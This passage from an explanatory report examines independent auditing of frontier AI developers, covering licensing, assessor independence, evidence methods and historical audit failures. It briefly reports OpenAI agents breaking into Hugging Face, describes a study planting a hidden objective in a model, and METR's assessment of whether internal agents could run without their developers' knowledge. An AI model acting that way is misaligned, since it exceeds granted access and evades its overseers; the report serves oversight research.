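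Designation under SB 813 comes closer to proof of competence, since applicants have to disclose their methods in advance. But developers do not have to hire a designated organisation, or commission an audit at all. The law gives them a small incentive to commission one, because an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

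According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The presumption would have brought the certifiers plenty of customers, many of them hoping for a lenient certifier. A June draft instead had a state commission write both minimum and advanced safety standards. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the verification organisations under that draft as "effectively super-auditors". The final law drops the commission and leaves working groups to help identify standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against a defined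 set of expectations, and called the laws a first step.

California already licenses individual assessors. California Air Resources Board's *Executive Order H-24-145* accredits one named person as a lead verifier of companies' greenhouse gas reports. SB 813 would designate organisations instead, and an organisation's best specialists could resign soon after the state approves it. The organisation would have to report changes to its application only once a year, starting no earlier than twelve months after designation. Naming a few specialists in each designation, and requiring prompt notice when one of them leaves, would largely solve this problem.

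### From voluntary designation to a licence

Newsom's September order also asked for advice on strengthening the law. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises its main proposals. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment.

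Verification organisations would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also suggests that officials consider assigning assessors to companies, and proposes a surcharge on assessors' fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

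None of this is law. Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* on 26 November that Newsom's administration had drafted legislation he wanted passed before he left office. Lawmakers were due back on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but his statement, as CalMatters quoted it, didn't mention licences for assessors.

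Compulsory assessment by licensed firms would make the shortage of assessors more urgent. If the state set strict standards, it might license only two or three firms, and developers would have to queue for them. Offshore operators faced a mild form of this in 2015, when there were four accredited firms. With lax standards, the state would avoid the queue but license teams that can't do the work. Provisional licences for narrow subjects, such as cybersecurity tests, seem a better way to start, because a small specialist group could qualify for what it already does well.

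### How many people can do the work

Specialists in testing frontier models are scarce, though auditors in general are not. The four largest accounting firms together employ about one and a half million people, while Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest employers of such specialists outside industry, had around a hundred technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025. METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, received about $17 million from a group of philanthropists in 2024. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute started in January 2026 with $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, a budget of about $460,000 per person per year including all other costs. These organisations also do research, and the last of them doesn't plan to audit companies itself, so their staff numbers overstate how many people are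 free for audits.

Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, drawn by pay that universities can't match. The first claim is plausible, because the best way to learn how a frontier model behaves is to work on one, and few people outside the companies can do that. The PhD figure doesn't prove it, since the private sector includes banks and carmakers as well as frontier developers.

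Governments also have trouble recruiting competent assessors. According to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials dismissed him within days. The dismissal suggests that pay isn't the only obstacle. The author, a former White House staffer who states that the views are not OpenAI's, knew of nobody in the administration with frontier AI experience, though this was based on personal acquaintance rather than a count.

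The shortage of assessors is worse because the work covers so many fields. Evaluation guidelines described by Jefferson Public Radio call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and for attention to the incentives inside the company. An audit limited to catastrophic risk would cover fewer subjects, but it would still need different people for biology, hacking and the behaviour of autonomous models.

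### Secondment, mixed teams and training

Borrowing practitioners, as the nuclear industry does, would quickly bring in the right knowledge. The practice works there partly because nuclear operators rarely compete for the same customers and all suffer if one of them has an accident. An accident at one AI developer would also hurt the others, but AI developers compete fiercely. An engineer on loan from one of them would have to assess either their own employer, judging colleagues they will return to, or a rival, learning secrets their employer would want.

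Seconded engineers could still help without entering either company. They could spend six months with an assessor building tests, training its staff and reviewing anonymised results, while others do the audit. Former employees are another source of expertise, but AB 1405 bars them for twelve months from auditing work they were materially responsible for at their old company. Like the twelve-month rule for internal auditors, this is sensible, but by the time they can audit that work, their knowledge is a few releases out of date.

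Mixed teams are easier to arrange. A professional auditor can lead, choose the samples and make sure that every finding has evidence, while a machine-learning engineer repeats the safety tests. But the leader may not be able to tell when the engineer is wrong. A second specialist working separately would reduce this risk. If each specialist misses a given weakness three times in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it about one time in eleven. Two people who learned the job at the same developer will probably overlook many of the same things, so the second should come from elsewhere. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators similarly asked developers to give access to several evaluation groups, in a letter reported by Jefferson Public Radio.

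Training takes longer but is the only one of these remedies that adds people. Engineers can probably learn auditing faster than auditors can learn engineering. Standard courses for lead auditors last about five days, followed by supervised audits, whereas becoming good at finding weaknesses in models takes years. Assessors should therefore recruit technical people first and have experienced auditors supervise their first few assignments.

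It is less clear how anyone would test the graduates. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A written exam would mostly test whether people can repeat methods that may not work.

Other fields have a better way to check the competence of testing laboratories, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents it knows and checks their results. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tried something similar with AI. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth had no access to the model's internal workings or its training data, so it may have failed more for lack of access than for lack of skill.

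A licensing body could do the same with ten models, each with one planted fault, and require candidates to find at least eight. A team that finds half of such faults would pass about 5 per cent of the time, and one that finds 90 per cent would pass about 93 per cent of the time. The set should also include sound models, because otherwise a team could pass by reporting a fault in every model. The organisers would have to keep inventing new faults, and the test would still measure only how well candidates find the kinds of fault the organisers had thought to plant.

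## Keeping the assessor independent of the company it assesses

Even a highly skilled assessor may leave a fault out of the report if the company paying for it can hire someone else next year. In most industries the assessed company chooses its assessor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from an AI developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report makes it 30 percentage points more likely to lose the client, that report costs the firm $3 million in expected fees.

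Letting companies choose their assessors can distort the results without any bribery. Some assessors are stricter than others, and companies tend to keep the ones who give them less trouble. Lenient firms therefore take work from strict ones, even if every assessor believes what they sign.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different terms produce different reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there had required heavily polluting plants to hire a certified private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers worked with the regulator to change these terms for about half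 of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

Audit prices in the old market were grounds for suspicion even before anyone repeated a measurement. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a complete audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

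In 2009 and 2010, 233 plants came under new terms, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new terms had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges came unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within two weeks. The colleges never audited these plants themselves.
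- In the second year the fund paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old terms, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the limit for dust in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings were just below the limit, so the plants appeared to comply without the readings being suspiciously low.

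Across all pollutants, auditors under the old terms reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new terms reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of terms at once also reported more violations at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the programme. Some false reporting continued, because readings just below the dust limit were still much more common in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' checks.

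Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average.) Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues argue that this is because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened or ordered closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70 per cent of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of those against plants just above it.

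The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old terms, and it shrinks to 0.11 if the top 1 per cent of readings are capped, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

### Why nobody can say which change worked

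Each plant under the new terms got the whole package, so the experiment shows the effect of the package but not of each part alone. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few per group for a reliable answer. Some combinations also make little sense. An auditor known for leniency would still attract clients if auditors weren't randomly assigned, whoever paid the fee. Without repeat checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

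Reported pollution at plants under the new terms jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect. But the researchers hadn't randomised the timing, so something else that changed at the same moment could have contributed. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old terms, apparently because they realised that someone might check them there too.

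Nobody has therefore shown that copying only the central fund would work. The researchers raised the money for the fund, so the experiment did not test a pool that the plants paid into. It also lasted only two years, perhaps too short a time for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

### Payment and familiarity in factory audits

A much larger set of audits gives a rough idea of how much payment and familiarity each matter. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009, mostly for brands that bought from the factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations, such as locked emergency exits or underpaid wages.

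| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 7% more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | About 5% more |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | About 0.14 more violations per audit |

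Auditors with longer service also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A postgraduate degree made no clear difference.

These comparisons follow the same factory over time, so they don't simply reflect factories with more violations hiring certain auditors. They also allow for the general fall in violations from one audit to the next, which could otherwise make a returning auditor look lenient when the factory had improved. But nobody repeated these audits the way the colleges did in Gujarat, so the true number of violations is unknown. The data also can't show whether returning auditors overlooked violations, trusted the managers too much or took bribes.

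The 8 per cent effect is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat, though the two measures are not directly comparable. One possible reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who paid, so even a factory that paid for its audit had little power to choose its auditor. If so, letting a company choose its assessor does more harm than having it pay for the assessment.

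### Brumadinho

On 25 January 2019 a dam holding waste from an iron ore mine collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, including two unborn children. Four months earlier the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable. The mine's owner, Vale, had hired the subsidiary. Vale needed such a declaration twice a year to keep the dam operating, according to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026).

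Estado de Minas' *Caso Brumadinho* (2026) reports that people suing TÜV SÜD cite internal messages from May 2018 in which employees worried about losing contracts with Vale if they refused to certify its dams. Makoto Namba, a TÜV SÜD engineer, testified that a Vale executive had pressed him to issue the declaration, but the executive denied it. Gazeta's *Vale usou empresa de auditoria para obstruir órgãos de fiscalização* reports both accounts and quotes a prosecutor who said that in November 2018 Vale used TÜV SÜD's documents to support a request to close an official inquiry into the dam's safety. If so, the certificate not only failed to warn people but also helped keep other investigators away.

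TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the engineers followed Brazilian rules, and that government inspectors found no safety problem two months before the collapse.

Almost eight years later, no court has decided whether the company is liable. In Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims, together with two municipalities, are claiming more than €600 million. The court began hearing TÜV SÜD's engineers on 2 December 2026, and Último Segundo expects no ruling before 2027. In Brazil, criminal hearings against employees of both companies began in February 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026).

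Brazil's Superior Court of Justice upheld a fine of 86 million reais against Vale for withholding information about the dam's stability, Brasil de Fato reported. In April 2026, the court allowed the criminal case against Vale's former chief executive to resume, according to Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026).

The most serious official finding against TÜV SÜD so far comes from an administrative body, Brazil's comptroller general (CGU). Its legal opinion concluded that the company's Brazilian subsidiary had fraudulently issued two stability declarations in 2018 (CGU, 2023). The fine was only 18,000 reais, or about €3,000. Officials had first calculated 22.7 million reais, but the CGU's lawyers held only the subsidiary responsible and therefore counted only its revenue, Mercado&Consumo reported. The subsidiary said it would appeal. According to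 Por Dentro de Minas, a Brazilian judge also suspended the subsidiary's dam-safety work, which probably cost it far more than the fine.

### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the usual remedies weakens a different hold that the company has over its assessor.

| Remedy | What it weakens | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation: the company must change assessor every few years | The hope of keeping a client for decades | Each new assessor has to learn how the company works | The company still chooses the next one |
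| Ban on consulting for assessed companies | The fear of losing bigger contracts | Assessors give up income | The assessment fee still comes from the company |
| Cooling-off period between working for the company and assessing it, or the reverse | Loyalty to old colleagues and hopes of a job | Scarce experts can't do the work they know best | Friendships and shares can outlast it |
| Assignment by a regulator | The need to please the company to get work | The regulator must know which team suits which company | Officials may have favourites or political motives |
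| Pooled fees | Bargaining over price and payment | Someone must set fees and run the pool | Whoever controls the pool gains influence |
| Liability for false or careless reports | The profit from leniency | Insurance and more cautious, vaguer reports | Courts are slow, and small firms can't pay large damages |

Rotation did little to prevent false reports in Gujarat. Under the old terms, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Plants still got false reports because they could always choose another lenient auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of audit firms after Enron collapsed, but Congress left it out of its financial auditing reforms. California requires companies to change the verifiers of their greenhouse gas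 reports every six years.

Bans on consulting by auditors matter most where consulting pays better than auditing. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An AI assessor that helped a developer design its safeguards and later audited them would have the same conflict of interest, and would also be judging its own work.

Liability costs little until something goes wrong, but a small assessor may be unable to pay a penalty large enough to deter it. The firm described earlier would lose $3 million in expected fees by being honest. If a softened report had a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $60 million to outweigh the gain. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a small laboratory would go bankrupt first, so the threat of an even larger penalty would not deter it further. Compulsory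 insurance would help, provided that insurers knew enough to charge careless assessors more.

### How AI assessors are funded

An assessor can avoid the conflict by refusing the fee. METR says it accepts no payment for its model evaluations or risk assessments, though developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. CNBC (2026) reported that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and had fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR also took no payment for its report on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

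This policy removes the most obvious conflict of interest, and losing a developer's goodwill would do METR less financial harm than it would do a firm that depends on fees. But a developer that pays nothing can still refuse access to its next unreleased model, so an assessor whose reputation depends on seeing such models early has a reason to stay on good terms. Donations can also stop, and a donor may own shares in a developer.

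Anthropic is paying assessors directly for part of its programme. In September it announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would work inside the company to test safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would fund the work itself because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Accenture is also paid to help other companies adopt AI, so it has more commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers than a specialist laboratory would.

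Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond who pays for the current job, because an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report also has to consider whether it will lose other business. Other developers could notice how the auditor treated a rival.

Rules on other financial ties are less extensive in AI than in accounting. American financial auditors may not own shares in the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work on standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving in either direction between developers and audit firms. State laws in Illinois and California already cover some of these points.

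A waiting period does not remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares. Suppose an engineer left a developer two years ago with stock worth $5 million and now leads an audit of the company. If her report delayed a release and the company's value fell by 5 per cent, she would lose $250,000. Disclosure would tell readers about the conflict but would not eliminate it. She could be required to sell her shares before the audit, but employees of private companies often need the company's permission to sell, which would give the developer another way to influence her. A simpler rule would bar her from audits of the company while she owns its shares.

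### A market of private verifiers

Under the proposal with the most political support in the United States, the government would decide what level of safety developers must achieve and license private organisations to verify that they achieve it. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, promotes a similar one. Developers that volunteered for verification would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier could lose its licence if its clients fell short of the government's standards.

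Supporters expect verifiers to compete to find better ways of measuring safety, which officials writing detailed rules might not keep up with. Freedman shares the worry about payment, and told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on the big laboratories for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". He thinks licensing prevents this. Fathom helped draft language for the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI has supported the bill's provision for licensed verifiers.

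Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that a licence would not be enough. His example is the government-approved credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency refused the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that insisted on accurate ratings would have lost business immediately, while penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival.

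This objection applies more strongly to Fathom's version than to Hadfield and Clark's, which would let a verifier impose meaningful penalties on a developer. In Fathom's version, as Scholl describes it, the verifier's main sanction is to stop certifying the company, which would reduce the verifier's own income.

The evidence from Gujarat supports Scholl on the main point, since auditors there could also lose their licences for false reports. Revoking licences after bad outcomes would work even less well against rare disasters. Suppose strict verification keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at one developer to 0.1 per cent, and lenient verification lets it rise to 0.5 per cent. After ten years, the lenient verifier would still have a 95 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 99 per cent for the strict one, so a government that judged them by outcomes could hardly tell them apart.

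It would do better to inspect the verifiers' work, as the American accounting board inspects finished audits, and to withdraw licences for bad work before anyone is hurt. This would answer part of Scholl's criticism, but strict verifiers would still lose clients if developers could choose their own verifier.

Verifiers assigned to companies at random can still have a reason to improve. Scholl thinks they would have none, because they don't have to win clients, and that random assignment would therefore ruin the proposal even though it would solve the shopping problem. But in Gujarat, auditors who could not compete for plants still earned more if their readings were accurate, and the evidence suggests that they responded. A regulator could similarly give more work or higher fees to verifiers that do well in repeat tests. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same chimney again within days.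 Verifiers of AI models would be harder to score, because nobody can measure a model's true chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator would have to score them on narrower questions, such as whether a second team could get past a filter that the verifier had approved.

### Few developers and few assessors

Some of these remedies are much weaker for frontier AI, which has perhaps six large American developers and a handful of groups able to assess them. Gujarat, by comparison, had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants.

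Suppose a regulator has licensed four assessors and must assign one at random to a developer. One of them did the last audit and has to rotate off. Another employs several people who recently left the developer. A third has no biologists. Only one is left, so the developer knows in advance which assessor it will get. Rotation would also bring the same firms back every few years, and a firm that had been strict with one developer would soon need work from another.

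In a market with few assessors, each has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give auditors better incentives, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works. That applies to AI developers, because a new assessor may need months to understand their internal tools and tests.

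Rotating individuals is more practical than rotating firms. One company carried out all the factory audits, and reported violations fell when the same auditor returned. A developer could therefore keep the same assessing organisation for five years while the lead assessor changed every two. Rotation matters most for embedded assessors, who see the same colleagues every day. The assessing organisation would lose some knowledge at each change, but it could limit this by replacing half the team at a time.

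Pooled fees suit a small industry. At the budget of about $460,000 per person that one new AI auditing institute planned, thirty assessors would cost around $14 million a year. Six developers would each pay $2.3 million, less than half a per cent of the yearly revenue at which Illinois requires an audit. Collecting the money from six companies would also be easy, but a voluntary pool would lose a sixth of its income whenever one left, so a developer could threaten to leave over a report it disliked. The law would have to make the levy compulsory and fix it in advance, and developers should have no say in who receives the money.

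Repeat checks need fewer people than a complete second audit. If an assessor softened five test results and a second team had a 20 per cent chance of repeating each test, the team would repeat at least one of the five about two times in three. The checker should not be one of the other three assessors, who might go easy on a colleague who will check their work next year. The colleges that did the repeat checks in Gujarat had no such reason to be lenient. For AI, a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the checks because it doesn't compete for audit fees, though it too depends on developers for early access to their models.

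## Getting access and gathering evidence

Even an independent assessor can learn only what a company lets them see. Nearly all the evidence about the company's safety is on its own premises and computers, so the terms of access limit what anyone can justifiably conclude.

### Six ways to check one control

Suppose an assessor visits the chemical plant with the 40 relief valves to find out whether its yearly bench tests protect the vessels. She can use six methods, described here roughly from weakest to strongest.

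She starts with documents. The written procedure shows what the managers want to happen, but not whether anyone follows it. She can also judge whether the procedure makes sense, for instance whether it includes a reminder for the technician to reopen the shut-off valve afterwards.

In interviews, the auditor learns what people say they do. A technician who is asked "Do you follow the procedure?" can safely answer only yes, so she meets him without his manager and asks him to describe the last valve that failed. If he and the planner disagree about who ordered the repair, she has found a gap that doesn't appear in any document. But interview accounts can be unreliable, because people forget things and some are afraid for their jobs.

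She then observes a test and sees the technician wipe gum off a valve before he puts it on the bench, a habit that no record would have shown her. Observation is limited too, because most people take more care while a stranger is watching (slightly fewer patients die in American hospitals during inspection weeks) and because she sees only one test out of 40.

A sample of records can cover the whole year. The auditor picks the records herself, because a manager would pick good ones. She traces each record to its valve, which can expose an invented test. She also picks valves on site and looks for their records, which can expose a valve missing from the planner's list. She would not find that valve if she sampled only from the list.

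She can also repeat the control by retesting a valve that passed last week and comparing the results, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. In a direct test, she uses her own method instead of the plant's. She takes a valve straight from the vessel, still dirty, and measures the pressure at which it opens.

The American accounting board's standards rank four of these methods in the same order: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and repetition of the control. Under these standards, inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. Each method has a close equivalent at an AI developer.

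| Method | At an AI developer | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the safety framework and the test procedures | Staff do something else |
| Interviews | Ask an engineer how the last release decision went | The engineer leaves out the awkward part |
| Observation | Sit in on a release meeting | Managers settled the matter the day before |
| Record sampling | Compare test logs with a list of models | The list omits a model that only staff use |
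| Repeating a control | Rerun the company's biological test on the released model | The test is a poor measure of the danger |
| Direct testing | Attack the filter with methods the company has not seen | Someone else finds an attack that the assessor missed |

The ranking is only a rough guide, because it also matters where the evidence comes from. A supplier's invoice is harder to fake than the plant's own spreadsheet, and a pressure curve stored by the test bench is stronger evidence than a tick on a form. Strong methods are also slow. If a direct test takes half a day, the assessor has time for only a few, so she uses the interviews and records to decide which valves to take out.

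### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an AI developer's engineers change its safeguard settings 10,000 times a year, and its rules require a second engineer to approve each change. An assessor draws 59 changes at random and finds an approval for every one. If 5 per cent of all changes lacked approval, the chance of drawing such a sample would be about 4.8 per cent (0.95^59). Auditors therefore say they have 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the changes lacked approval.

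For *n* clean records, the corresponding limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For larger samples, *p* is approximately 3/*n*.

| Records checked, all clean | Upper limit on the share of deviations, at 95% confidence | Chance that the sample includes one particular record out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.25% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |

Even if all 25 changes in a sample were approved, the assessor couldn't rule out that one change in ten lacks approval. If one of the 59 changes had no approval, the upper limit on the share of unapproved changes would rise to about 8 per cent. The assessor would then have to check 93 changes in total, with no second deviation, to bring the limit back to 5 per cent.

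The last column matters most for catastrophic risk. Suppose that one of the 10,000 changes switched off the filter on biological questions for a week, and that a dangerous user noticed. The assessor's sample of 59 would have a 0.6 per cent chance of including that change. She would need to read 9,500 records to have a 95 per cent chance. She could still justifiably conclude that fewer than 5 per cent of changes lacked approval, but that would allow for almost 500 unapproved changes, and one can be enough for a disaster. That change may not even count as a deviation, since a tired colleague could have approved it.

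Random samples work well for measuring how often people break a rule when each breach does about the same harm. For rare and catastrophic failures, an assessor should choose records by their possible consequences. If 40 of the 10,000 changes touched the biological filter, she can read all 40 and draw her random sample from the rest. A developer releases so few major models a year that she can also examine every release decision. Software can check all 10,000 changes for a missing approval, but it can't find a change that nobody logged.

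This approach depends on knowing in advance which changes are dangerous. The assessor is more likely to identify them if she works backwards from the harm, asking which safeguards would all have to fail before someone got usable help with a weapon, and who can switch each of them off. She will still miss routes to harm that neither she nor the company has thought of.

The same arithmetic applies to direct tests. If 59 attacks chosen at random all fail, the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of such attacks would succeed. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 attacks, all of which fail. Even that limit would understate the risk, because real attackers don't choose at random but look for an attack that works and then share it. The assessor's report therefore needs to state how many skilled people tried to break the filter,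 for how long and with what tools.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. For years it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company separate from the TÜV SÜD of the Brumadinho case, assessed PIP's quality system under European law. Its auditors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. They never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested.

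French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. The founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered his staff to hide it from the certifier. The staff knew about each visit in advance, so they had time to clear away the containers and the paperwork.

Purchase records are harder to hide, because the supplier keeps a copy. Suppose a factory sells 100,000 implants in a year, each with 300 grams of gel, so it needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show that it bought only ten tonnes of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else. An auditor could do that calculation in an afternoon without knowing any chemistry, but would need to see the invoices, and nobody at TÜV Rheinland asked for them.

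Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed in 2012, sued the certifier for €40,000. She argued that checking the invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court left it largely to national law whether a negligent certifier owes patients compensation.

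Under the law as the ruling described it, certifiers had to investigate further only once they had grounds for suspicion, yet they were free to skip the methods most likely to produce such grounds. The EU's newer regulation on medical devices, adopted two months later, requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the product.

An assessor could easily check an AI developer unannounced by opening an ordinary customer account and testing whether the filter works there. For the equivalent of the gel calculation, she could add up the computing power used by every model on the company's list and compare the total with what the company bought or rented. A large gap could mean that someone trained a model that isn't on the list.

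### METR's exercise with four developers

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outsiders have tested early versions of the company's models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, their work covered subjects such as hacking and planning laboratory experiments. In 2026 some developers also began to let assessors see more of what happens inside their companies.

METR organised the broadest exercise, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed whether AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge or permission. The assessment window lasted four weeks. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They also supplied non-public information about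 what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

METR combined this information with its own tests and with published documents. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It assessed each company as a whole and did not wait for a product launch, so it could cover models the public had never used. It wrote a private report for each participant before publishing a joint one.

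The design has a serious weakness, which METR itself acknowledges. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined and left because the results looked bad. METR also acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the developers, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

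Much of the evidence came from the companies' own statements. METR could test a model's abilities directly, but in four weeks it would have found it harder to detect that a company had described its monitoring too favourably.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic

Anthropic has since gone further with METR. In October it announced that six METR staff had received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. It is building a system with three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

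- Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report on these terms.
- The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- The top tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is the only assessor in it so far.

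Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture. The exclusion of architectural details could matter to some assessments, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that people can read.

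Anthropic compares the METR team to resident bank examiners. Their daily work is similar, but bank examiners have access under federal law, whereas METR has it because Anthropic agreed. Anthropic lists access as one of four things an assessor needs, along with expertise, independence and freedom to publish.

METR had already done another study at Anthropic, between 12 August and 29 October, on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said this work was separate from the embedded programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The study is a good example of how an assessor weighs evidence of very different quality.

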